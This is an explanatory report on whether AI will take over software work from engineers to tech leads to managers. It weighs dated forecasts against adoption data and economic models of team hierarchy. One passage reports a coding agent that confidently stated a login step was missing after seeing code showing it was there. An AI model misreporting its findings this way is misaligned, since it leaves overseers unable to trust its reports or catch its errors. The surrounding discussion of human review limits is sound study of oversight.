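# AI and the Automation of Software Work, from Engineers to Tech Leads to Managers: The Prediction and the Evidence for Its Pace

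## What do engineers, tech leads and managers do, and what is AI predicted to take over?

Many people in the AI industry expect AI to take over software work in stages, starting with writing code, then the design and review work of senior engineers, then the planning that managers do. They expect people to move up after each stage to work that AI cannot yet do, until people only state what they want built. Some heads of AI companies have predicted dates for these stages, and a few of those dates have passed.

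Judging the prediction requires knowing something about a software team's daily work, much of which has little to do with writing code.

### One feature, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers split a payment across two cards. The request goes to a product manager, who decides what the product should do and for whom. The product manager talks to customers and the finance department, then writes requirements, which state what the software must do but not how to build it. These would settle whether two cards is the limit, what the customer sees when a bank declines the second card, and where the money goes when someone returns half the order.

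A tech lead then designs the change. If the shop's database can store only one card per order, the tech lead has to decide how to store two and in what sequence to charge them. A safe sequence is to have both banks reserve the money before the shop takes any of it, so that if the second card fails, the customer hasn't been charged for only part of the order. The tech lead also splits the design into tasks (the database change, the charging logic, the checkout page, the refund screen) and assigns them. Most teams record each task as an "issue" in an online tracker, where engineers can also debate unclear requirements.

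An engineer then writes the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual routine. The engineer works on a separate branch of the codebase, saves related changes in bundles called commits and, when the task is complete, opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. During this work, the engineer also tests the code by writing small programs that decline the second card or cut the connection halfway through, and checks that the totals still add up.

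Code review comes next. A colleague, often the tech lead, reads the pull request, asks for corrections and then merges it into the codebase. Deployment puts the new version on the shop's live servers, often for a small share of customers at first. Maintenance lasts as long as the feature does. Three months later, the accountants may notice that some refunds are a cent short, and an engineer who has never seen the refund code has to find out why.

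The engineering manager is responsible for the team's people, priorities and results. They affect every step in this sequence but have no step of their own. They put split payments ahead of the new search page, hire the engineers, and notice that the only one who understands refunds is about to go on leave. Small teams often give two of these roles to the same person.

Product managers and engineering managers do different jobs. The trade publication CIO Dive separates the product development life cycle, which covers deciding what to build, from the software development life cycle, which covers coding, testing and deploying. Forecasters who say that people will end up only stating what they want are describing a job closest to the product manager's. An engineering manager's work is largely about people, and it is less clear what will happen to that work on a team with very few people.

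### How scope grows with seniority

An engineer here is someone whose main work is building software to an agreed description. Companies also use the terms "implementer" and "individual contributor". An engineer's rank mostly reflects the scope of their work. Haldar's *LLMs eat entry-level SWEs* (large language models and software engineers) describes the ladder that most technology companies share. On this ladder, someone more senior breaks a system into well-defined tasks, and the entry-level engineer implements them, debugs them and gets them running. Mid-level and senior engineers work with less guidance and are responsible for larger pieces of the system.

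Many companies call the rank above senior engineer "staff engineer." DX, a company that sells measurements of developer productivity, reports in its *AI Impact Report* (2026) that people at this level and higher spend more time mentoring and reviewing than writing new code. The tech lead is usually a senior or staff engineer who designs the system, splits the work into tasks, assigns them and reviews the results. On a payment system, for example, the tech lead is responsible for whether it works, and the engineering manager is responsible for the people who build it.

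On this view, tasks become vaguer with each step up the career ladder. A new graduate could reasonably be asked to "make the refund screen accept two cards", but not to "work out how we should handle money that belongs to two banks at once". Haldar therefore expected AI to start with the easy, unambiguous tasks, and acknowledged that his forecast was more speculative for more senior roles.

### How much of the job is writing code

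Software developers spend less of their time coding than most outsiders assume. The best primary figure comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft survey sent to 6,000 randomly selected developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024. The 484 who completed it reported how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the last five workdays. Coding took about 11% of their time, or a little over four hours in a forty-hour week. Communication and meetings took about 12%, debugging 9%, architecture and design 6%, and code review 5%, with the remainder spread over activities such as security, customer support tickets and documentation. Asked for their ideal week, the same developers gave coding only about 20%.

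The figure relies on respondents' memory and comes from one company. Only 8% of those invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push that may have distorted the week. The figure also covers only the coding of new features, because Kumar and colleagues put debugging, tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) in other categories.

Still, a different method gives a similar result. The *Global Code Time Report*, an older analysis of activity logged in code editors, found that the median developer coded for 55 minutes on Wednesdays, the busiest day, and 46 on Fridays, or 10% to 11% of an eight-hour day. The survey figures collected in *Knowledge Activation* (2026) include 16% from both the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian.

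Other estimates are much higher, usually because they define the measure differently. *Knowledge Activation* also cites a 2025 survey in which 46% of developers said coding took more than 60% of their working time, but "coding" there included debugging, refactoring and similar work. The consultancy Bain & Company puts writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of the time from initial idea to product launch, not of an engineer's week. Definition does not obviously explain the higher figure in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), where 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated that writing code took 29% of a regular week, ahead of meetings at 17% and debugging at 14%. That sample, from two Californian sites, is too small to overturn the Microsoft result, but it is a reason to treat 11% as the low end of a plausible range. Whichever figure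 is right, the share of time spent coding limits how much a team can gain from faster coding alone.

The figure also predates coding agents. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports that by April 2025 about 82% of the engineers surveyed, all of whom used AI tools, felt they were spending less time writing code. The share of engineers' time that goes to coding may well have shrunk since 2024.

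### From coding assistants to coding agents

Two kinds of tool have driven that change. The first, the coding assistant, suggests or writes code while a person works. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, previewed its assistant Copilot in 2021 and launched it in June 2022. Copilot was the first coding assistant to be widely used. Early versions worked like autocomplete, proposing the next few lines based on the code around the cursor, which the engineer could accept or ignore.

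A coding agent carries out a task over many steps, running and testing the code itself. Agents came into general use from early 2025. At first an engineer typically watched the agent edit files and approved its changes as it went. On 19 May 2025 GitHub released an agent that works alone. An engineer assigns it an issue as they would a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and prepares a draft pull request, which the engineer then merges or sends back for revisions. Demirer and colleagues point out that the two ways of working are no longer clearly separate, since tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now do both.

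For the split payment, an assistant would fill in lines of the refund function as the engineer typed. An agent would take the issue about the refund screen and return a finished proposal. The engineer using the agent hands out a task and reviews the result, which are two of the things a tech lead does. This is a small example of the predicted upward move.

By mid-2026, developers were using agents to write much of their code, though to varying degrees. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July. On average, respondents said that agents had fully generated about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month, and that they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged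 the midpoints.) Only around 22% relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. Among senior developers the share was about a quarter, higher than among juniors.

Demirer and colleagues offer definitions that help determine when AI has "taken over" a step. AI *augments* a step when it makes each hour of a person's own work on it more productive, as autocomplete does. It *partially automates* a step when it produces the output but a person must review it before it is useful. They write the useful output of such a step as min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the hours a person spends reviewing, and *φ* is the amount a person can review per hour. If an agent opens 40 pull requests in a week and an engineer has ten hours to review them at two an hour, only 20 count as useful output, and a faster agent would not raise that number. *Full automation* is the limit as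 *φ* grows without bound and no review is needed.

They judge that autocomplete augments only the writing of lines, while agents that work alone partially or fully automate everything up to the pull request. They give none of the tools a role in assembling whole projects or releasing them. Their scheme has no layers for requirements and design, though they suggest that the same logic would apply, with AI proposing designs and people choosing among them.

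### Order, pace and end point

The prediction bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

AI is predicted to take over coding first, then design and review, and planning last. This order follows seniority, not the order in which a team works, where design comes before coding and review after it. The prediction would be wrong if AI moved into several steps at once, and there are signs of that. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described using agents to draft and check product requirements documents as well as to build features and fix bugs. The study did not set out to measure how common each use was, so it shows that agents are used in planning but not how much of that work they do. Drafting a requirements document also falls short of deciding what should be in it.

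The pace is how soon each stage is predicted to arrive. The predicted order could be right even if the dates are wrong by many years. Several quantities are treated as evidence of the pace, and they can change at very different rates. A team may write the refund code in half the time but still ship split payments in the same month as before because the finance department took three weeks to agree on the rules. Coding time, the amount of finished software, and AI's progress in design and planning therefore need separate measurements.

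The final stage of the prediction is that people will eventually only specify what they want, which is a stronger condition than no longer writing code. Vella and Blincoe found engineers moving into what they call supervisory engineering work, in which they direct the AI, evaluate its output and correct its errors. An engineer who reads every pull request that touches customers' money is supervising. For that engineer to only specify, AI would have to fully automate, in the sense above, every step below the requirements, including dealing with a cent that goes missing three months later.

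### Tasks and titles

All three claims are about tasks, but people often take them to be about jobs. A job title covers many tasks, and employers can change those tasks without changing the title. The 22% of respondents who told JetBrains that agents generate nearly all their code still described themselves as professional developers.

Automating a task also does not necessarily move engineers to higher-level work. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, used language models to help sort about 17 million work tickets from 500 firms into twelve kinds of task. They classed a kind as exposed to AI if it relied on coding and needed little company-specific knowledge. Before firms adopted the AI coding tools Copilot or Cursor, exposed tasks made up 54% of an engineer's monthly tickets. After adoption, that share rose by one percentage point, though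 it should have fallen if engineers had moved to higher-level work. Chen and Stratton warn that more autonomous agents may have very different effects. Because they counted tickets rather than hours, engineers may also be completing the same mix of tickets with less time spent typing.

People in other occupations can also take on software engineers' tasks. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks with Claude at nearly the same rate as software engineers, where success means a verifiable result such as passing tests. This does not show that an accountant can do an engineer's job, because people choose their own tasks and the accountant probably attempts easier ones. But it does mean that a count of software engineers leaves out some of the people who now produce code and includes others who have stopped writing it.

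## Who has predicted this shift, and did the dated predictions come true?

Nobody prominent seems to have explicitly predicted that AI would take over from engineers, then tech leads, then managers, but a number of overlapping forecasts each cover part of that sequence. Most were made since early 2025, and many come from people whose companies sell AI coding tools. These people gain when others believe their forecasts, though they also see new models before anyone else does.

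### Versions of the forecast

Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer then working at the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, came closest to describing the whole shift from engineer to tech lead to manager. His *Revenge of the junior developer*, published on 22 March 2025, divided programming into six overlapping waves: coding by hand (2022), autocomplete (2023), chat (2024), single coding agents (the first half of 2025), clusters of agents that one developer runs in parallel (the second half of 2025) and fleets (2026). In a fleet, AI supervisors watch over groups of coding agents and call in a person only when an agent gets badly stuck. One developer might have one group sorting old bug reports, a second building features and a third moving the system to a new architecture.

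Yegge drew this as an organisation chart in which every individual contributor works like a second-level line manager, or a manager of managers. In his version, engineers rise two levels at once because AI takes over coding and its day-to-day supervision at nearly the same time. He said little about the human managers already above them.

Microsoft's *AI at Work* describes a gentler version, in which everyone keeps a job but the developer's work moves from creating to editing to directing. A director writes a specification, hands an entire task to an agent, limits what the agent may do and judges the finished product.

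*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts a different set of stages. The first, in March 2027, is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. The second, in August 2027, is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments. The scenario is about AI companies rather than ordinary software companies, but the order is similar, with AI learning to carry out well-defined work before it learns to decide what work is worth doing.

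The most quoted forecast came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Programmers would still have to specify what an app was for, make the main design decisions, fit new code to other people's and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while they still did those tasks, and would eventually take over the tasks too. He gave dates only for the coding.

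### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all code" by the end of the year. Read that way, the forecast failed. In September 2025, six months after the talk, no large survey or company outside the AI industry was reporting anything near 90%.

Amodei has defended a narrower reading of his forecast. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought the forecast was false because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

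Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, checked the claim a little over seven months after the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but only about 50% across the company. If the count included all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

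The 50% figure is an informed estimate based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and Redwood's author had predicted that the forecast would not come true. But Amodei's own September range started at 70%, so even by his account the whole company had not reached 90% by the deadline. Redwood's author expected the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

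Anthropic's later figures roughly fit that estimate. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders had been quoting 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. It calls the lower figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes files that ordinary programs generated, not people. The true share of merged code may therefore have been near 90% by May 2026, about eight months after the deadline.

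Amodei's twelve-month forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026. The stronger claim, that it would be, clearly did not hold, even at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quoted Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, saying in January that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code itself. Cherny later said Claude Code had been writing all of its own code since roughly the previous autumn. Either he and the spokesperson were counting different things, or one of them was wrong.

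### What "share of code written by AI" measures

The share is AI-written lines divided by total lines, and companies decide what to include in each. Some count lines merged to production, others count all "new code", and others don't say. Google (2024) and Google (2026) provide the most consistent series, which counts new code that AI generated and engineers then approved. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* reports Snap's share.

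| Whose code | When | AI's share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | over 25% | new code that engineers reviewed and accepted | Google |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | about 30% | the chief executive's estimate | Nolan |
| Google | autumn 2025 | 50% | new code that engineers approved | Google |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines, by an outside estimate | Redwood Research |
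| US programmers on GitHub | published January 2026 | about 29% | Python functions, in a study in *Science* | Nolan |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | company-wide, method not stated | Nolan |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code that engineers approved | Google |
| Snap | spring 2026 | 65% | new code | *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | lines merged to production and traced to Claude | Anthropic |

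Google's share tripled in eighteen months, and its figures are the best evidence that the trend extends to large, old codebases. In a mid-2026 JetBrains survey, professional developers said agents had fully generated about 47% of their recent code, which suggests that the industry as a whole was well behind the leading companies.

Targets can also differ more than they seem to. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year, but Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers wrote equal amounts and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet that target with AI writing about 49% of its code.

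Even a careful measurement of AI's share of code doesn't show how much work AI has taken over, because teams use agents both to replace their own typing and to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose an engineer typed 500 lines a week before agents. If she now types 100 and an agent writes 900, AI's share is 90% and she types a fifth of what she used to. If she still types 500 and the agent adds 4,500 lines of dashboards and throwaway tools, AI's share is also 90%, but she types as much as before.

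Redwood's author guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive as without AI, because code now takes so little effort to produce that people have AI write a lot of low-value code, and because AI companies encourage staff to use their own products as much as possible. Anthropic likewise warns that its count of lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

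Writing the code also doesn't mean finishing it. In *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, an engineering leader reports that AI tools now write nearly every pull request at one company, "at least in the first pass". Counting who wrote the lines doesn't measure the work engineers do on a draft after that pass.

### Amodei's steps, from code to jobs

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar objection with Amodei in February 2026. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, have written all of that machine code for decades, so a count of lines is a poor measure of productivity. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei agreed. He called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", said people had repeatedly misunderstood him, and described a spectrum of steps that he considers far apart.

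At the first step AI writes 90% of the lines, and at the second it writes all of them. Amodei said the second step makes a big difference to productivity, but he did not explain why. One reason is that if a person still has to write a tenth of the code at the old speed, coding as a whole can never become more than ten times faster, however quickly AI writes the rest. The last tenth is also probably the hardest. An engineer who writes only the part of the refund code that splits the odd cent between two cards still has to understand everything around it, while one who writes no code may be able to get by on reading less.

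The next step is AI doing 90% of software engineers' end-to-end tasks. This counts tasks rather than lines of code. Amodei's examples were compiling code, setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos, few of which add many lines to a codebase. Microsoft's developers reported spending only about 11% of their week on coding in 2024, so AI could write every line and still leave most of an engineer's week unchanged.

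After that, Amodei predicts, AI does 100% of *today's* tasks. He emphasised that even this would not put software engineers out of work, because they could move to new, higher-level work in which they manage. This is his clearest statement of the upward move, and he gives no date for it.

He thinks the last step he described, 90% less demand for software engineers, will happen. Unlike the earlier steps, it depends on how much software people want once it is cheap to make. If each engineer produced ten times as much and customers wanted ten times as much, demand for engineers would stay the same. Cherny expects customers to want far more than that. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said 100 times more people would write code, or use agents to write it, though he doubted anyone would call them engineers.

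Amodei's spectrum also leaves out the most senior work. When Patel pointed out that part of Amodei's own job was writing long memos about his vision, Amodei replied that design documents counted as software engineering but the memos were the company's work. By that definition, AI could do 100% of today's software engineering tasks, including much of what tech leads do, and still not decide what the company should build.

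His claim that people misunderstood him is partly fair. In March 2025 he had said that programmers would still specify and design, and his forecast was about lines of code, not layoffs. But the misunderstanding doesn't show that the forecast came true on time. When he told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, he didn't mention what he had conceded to Benioff a few months before, that it was true of some teams but not of the whole company.

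### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

Yegge said that fleets of agents would arrive "by early 2026 at the latest", but added that his dates might slip by six months. The tools did arrive, and by 2026 he was promoting one himself. Gas Town, which he discussed in O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, is an open-source program that runs many agents at once under a managing agent named the Mayor. Google said in April that its engineers were "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces".

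Yegge had written that by the end of 2025 a software engineer's job would involve little direct coding and a lot of "agent babysitting", but in mid-2026 developers told JetBrains that they still wrote about 27% of their code by hand. Yegge now takes much the same view of companies' progress. According to the summary of his spring 2026 talk, *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (Yegge, 2026), almost no organisation is ready, and the delay comes from rigid divisions between departments, hiring freezes and mismatched trust between senior and junior engineers. He was right about what toolmakers could build, but his prediction about most developers' work was too early, even with his six extra months.

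Cherny made a similar forecast about the rest of the industry. He had said that AI wrote 100% of his code and that he did not make even small edits by hand, and in January 2026 he wrote on X that most of the industry would see similar figures "in the coming months". In the May-to-July survey, only around 22% of JetBrains' respondents relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. His forecast was more accurate for the newest companies. At a talk for the start-up investor Y Combinator that spring, he asked a couple of hundred founders whether Claude Code wrote all of their code, and half raised their hands. Their companies had only a few people and no old code to maintain, and Cherny, who asked the question, created Claude Code.

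His best-known prediction is about job titles. Munis (2026) reported in February, in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, that he expected that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and would code, and that the title "software engineer" would "start to go away" in favour of "builder". The headline suggested that engineers could go extinct within the year, which he had not said.

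The deadline for Cherny's prediction is 31 December 2026, a few weeks away. Roles have mixed on his own team, where the manager, who had not coded in 15 years, now codes, as do the product manager and the designer. But this doesn't follow the predicted order, because managers and designers are taking up coding while engineers are moving up out of it. For everyone else, the prediction is too loosely worded to fail outright, since a title can start to go away at one company and remain at every other. Anthropic was still calling its own staff "engineers" in June.

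Cherny, like Amodei, says people have taken his words out of context. His claim that coding is "solved" applied to the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple codebases. He told Platformer that coding is not solved for customers such as NASA, whose codebases are big and complicated, and that the model still makes mistakes there. He also said that typing code used to take perhaps half his day, with the rest going to users, ideas, debugging and planning.

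The boldest forecast with a date in 2026 is the one Amodei made at the World Economic Forum meeting in Davos that January. He said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. He prefaced this with "I don't know". That window opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027.

In June, a month before the window opened, Anthropic reported that its staff no longer had to tell Claude how to solve a problem, only what they wanted solved. But Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue still had large gaps, and so much code was arriving that human review had become a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues' term for this is partial automation. Going by Anthropic's account, "all" looks out of reach by January. "Most" could already be true at Anthropic if one counts tasks by number rather than by how much responsibility each carries.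 The models have improved in the several months since that account, though.

### Dates still to come

A few weeks after Davos, Amodei gave Patel a longer timetable for what sounds like the same thing, saying that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", which runs to February 2028. A model has to be able to do the work before it can be doing most of it, so the two forecasts are compatible only if the earlier date is right. He told Patel that he was deliberately making weaker claims than he believed. If that applies here, he actually expects it by January 2027 and gave February 2028 as a date he could defend against a sceptic.

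Several other predictions fall around 2027. Cherny said on Rachitsky's podcast in February 2026 that engineers still needed to understand the principles underneath their code, but that "in a year or two" this would not matter. Yegge expected hand-written code to gradually become obsolete around 2027. *AI 2027* puts its superhuman coder in March of that year and its superhuman researcher in August.

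Forecasts for automating research give later dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Appearing with Amodei at Davos, Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that AI will have all of people's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding would be easier to automate than most work, because people can check the output, but thought that finding the right question was much harder than answering it.

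Future predictions would be easier to check if forecasters were more specific and companies published more data. Redwood's author asked Anthropic to predict which software tasks AI would do on its own over the following three to twelve months, and how much faster engineers would work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they have, and which high-stakes decisions they let AI make. If a company published this data for its engineers each year, readers could see whether engineers had moved from writing code to reviewing it, and whether any had since moved on from reviewing.

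## Why would automation move up from coding to management, and why might it not?

Forecasters mostly gave dates and said little about why automation would move from coding to tech leads' work and then to management. Coding did come first, for easily identified reasons, but it is less clear that those reasons will lead AI to automate the other two. In some economic models, people move back down the career ladder as AI improves.

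### Why coding came first

A computer can check code by running tests, so a company can train a model on thousands of programming problems without people grading the answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and the company adjusts it to make passing attempts more likely. A test of the split-payment refund could run ten thousand made-up orders and confirm that the two refunds always add up to what the customer paid.

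Second Thoughts listed three more reasons in 2025. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, often with comments on why they wrote it that way. AI companies employ engineers, who know what a good coding tool should do but not what a good legal or medical tool should do. And these companies want to automate their own work, because faster engineers build the next model sooner. Coding tasks also tend to be short and well specified, at least in junior roles.

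Testing helps much less with a tech lead's work. When a lead chooses between storing two cards per order and building a general system for splitting money between any number of accounts, no test can show which design is better for the shop. The lead finds out a year later, when the shop adds gift cards, and even then nobody knows how the rejected design would have turned out. A manager who puts split payments ahead of the new search page gets even weaker feedback. Training data is also scarcer, since a codebase preserves the chosen design but rarely the reasons for choosing it. Code review is partly an exception, because a reviewer who thinks a refund comes out a cent short can prove it with a failing test. On these grounds, AI should take over the bug-finding part of a tech lead's job well before the design part.

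The other two reasons hold at every level. Engineers at AI companies know a tech lead's job about as well as they know coding, and a company that wants faster research gains from automating the choice of experiments as well as the code for them. So AI companies will probably keep trying to automate higher-level work even where data is poor. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improves AI at tasks it already does and extends it to new ones. When tasks depend on one another, more capital flows to the tasks with the least data, because those limit the rest. Even in the cases where AI eventually does everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run, as a power law. If that share fell in proportion to one over time, for example, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it took to reach 10%. This is a theoretical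 result about an entire economy, so it gives no dates for software, but it suggests that the last tasks will take longer to automate than the speed of the first ones implies.

### Why teams have a lead at all

The standard model of why firms have layers comes from the economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). It starts from the fact that firms often can't tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem, and that finding the right person takes time. The natural arrangement is for production workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. Software teams look much like this, with engineers handling ordinary tickets and taking unusual ones to the tech lead.

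A simple formula shows how many workers one lead can support. The version here is the one that Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use. Suppose each worker takes one unit of time to attempt one task and solves a share *z* of tasks alone. Each failure becomes a question that takes up *h* units of the lead's time. A team of *n* workers then produces *n*(1 − *z*) questions, which fill the lead's time when *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1. The largest team is therefore

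*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

If a question takes half a unit of the lead's time (*h* = 0.5) and workers solve 60% of tasks, one lead supports five workers, because five tasks produce two questions and two questions use up the lead's time. If workers solve 90%, the lead supports 20, because 20 tasks also produce two questions. The team becomes four times as large although each worker solves only one and a half times as many tasks. Team size depends on how often workers fail, so going from 90% to 95% would double the team to 40.

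The best theoretical case for automation moving up from coding to management is that as coding agents improve, each person can supervise more of them, until an engineer is running a fleet of agents like those Yegge describes.

### When the AI doesn't know it is wrong

Under the formula, the lead does no work on tasks that the workers finish. That makes sense only if workers notice when they fail, and AI agents often don't. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent worked on Microsoft's Azure software kit for Java. The agent reported that a login step for installing packages was missing, although it had already inspected code showing that the step was there. A lead who waited for questions would not have learned of the mistake, because the agent reported it as a finding and didn't ask for help.

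Suppose, then, that the lead has to check every result, and that each check takes *c* units of time on top of the time spent on failures. The largest team becomes

*n* = 1 / (*c* + *h*(1 − *z*)).

| Share of tasks agents solve | Lead answers questions only | Lead also checks everything, *c* = 0.1 | Lead also checks everything, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 agents | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 20 agents | 6.7 | 1.8 |
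| 100% | no limit | 10 | 2 |

In this version of the formula, better agents barely increase the number a lead can supervise. Even if agents never failed, a lead who had to check every task could supervise only 1/*c* agents. The formula therefore predicts a bottleneck in human review, like the one at Anthropic.

If a lead skips the checks, errors that the agents don't flag won't show up in the lead's workload. Suppose 20 agents solve 90% of their tasks and flag only half of their failures. The lead gets one question per round instead of two, so half the lead's time is free and there seems to be room for 20 more agents. But one wrong change per round goes out to customers.

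Even people who check everything miss some errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who read the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, missed small errors that mattered. The agent was answering questions, not writing software, but people reading a long log of a coding session face much the same problem.

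So the size of *c* matters more than the quality of the agents, and firms can reduce it. They can check less where mistakes do little harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that the best number of agents per person depends on how a firm weighs cost against reliability. A firm might check every change that touches customers' money and one in ten changes to an internal dashboard. Firms can also change what people check. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve the decisions and contracts that each change must satisfy, since those are short and stable, and that software check the changes against them. For example, a person can approve the rule "No customer ever pays for only part of an order" in a minute. This method is untested, and it protects only against mistakes that somebody thought to write a rule about.

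### When AI joins the hierarchy

Garicano's model has only human workers. Ide and Talamàs added AI agents that all have the same ability, and assumed enough computing power that human time is the limiting resource. In their model, *autonomous* AI can do a task itself or help others who get stuck, while *non-autonomous* AI can only help others. Their example of non-autonomous AI is GitHub Copilot in its original form.

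Whether autonomous AI moves people up or down depends on how capable it is. "Basic" AI, which knows about as much as the workers did, makes routine work cheap and increases the supply of workers. Firms then need more people to handle the exceptions, and the best of the former workers move up, as predicted. "Advanced" AI, which knows as much as the leads did, makes help with the exceptions cheap instead, and the least knowledgeable leads go back to routine work. AI could therefore keep taking over higher-level work, as the forecasters expect, while people stop moving up ahead of it.

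In this model, a lead who could solve a share *s* of all tasks and who supervises agents that solve a share *z* earns *n*(*s* − *z*), the size of the team times the lead's edge over each agent. With *h* = 0.5 and no checking, a lead who can solve 95% of tasks earns 5 × 0.35, or 1.75 tasks' worth of output, when the agents solve 60%. When the agents solve 90%, the lead earns 20 × 0.05, or 1, so pay falls by more than 40% even though the team is four times as large. Working alone would bring in 0.95, so once agents solve slightly more than 90% of tasks, the lead does better by giving up the team and taking tasks directly. Only a lead who could solve every task would lose no pay as the agents improved.

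In Ide and Talamàs's model, autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most. It helps the least knowledgeable only once it is good enough, and people whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always lose. Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs think this explains why studies of AI assistants tend to find the largest gains among beginners while employers advertise fewer junior office jobs. If they are right, studies of autocomplete tools are a poor guide to the effects of coding agents.

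The results assume that agents recognise their failures and pass them on, and that there is always more work to do. Either assumption could fail. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) considers what happens if computing power outgrows the supply of useful tasks. With autonomous AI, everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and only people who know more stay on to handle exceptions. A low "packaging cost", his term for the cost of turning a messy need into a specified task whose result someone can check, could prevent this. On a software team, product managers and tech leads do much of the packaging, so the value of their work would depend on how hard packaging remains.

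A single scale of knowledge also fits AI badly. An agent may know more about encryption than any tech lead and still not know that the finance department counts refunds by the calendar month. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) allow for two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead in one and people ahead in the other. AI tries each task first, and a lead's pay depends on the chance of succeeding where the AI has failed. Suppose AI solves 40 tasks in 100, and the lead can solve 20 of the 60 it passes on, or a third. Then AI improves at the things people do better, and learns to solve 8 of the lead's 20 tasks and 24 of the 40 that nobody could solve. The lead now receives 28 tasks and solves 12, or 43%. Fewer tasks need a person, but an hour of the lead's time is worth more because less of it goes on tasks the lead can't solve.

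That outcome is possible only if people can't fully combine their knowledge with the AI's. If the lead can always finish what the agent couldn't, improving the AI where it is weak always lowers the lead's pay. Software is probably closer to this case than most work is, because engineers can often build on an agent's half-working draft.

### Why the remaining tasks can gain value

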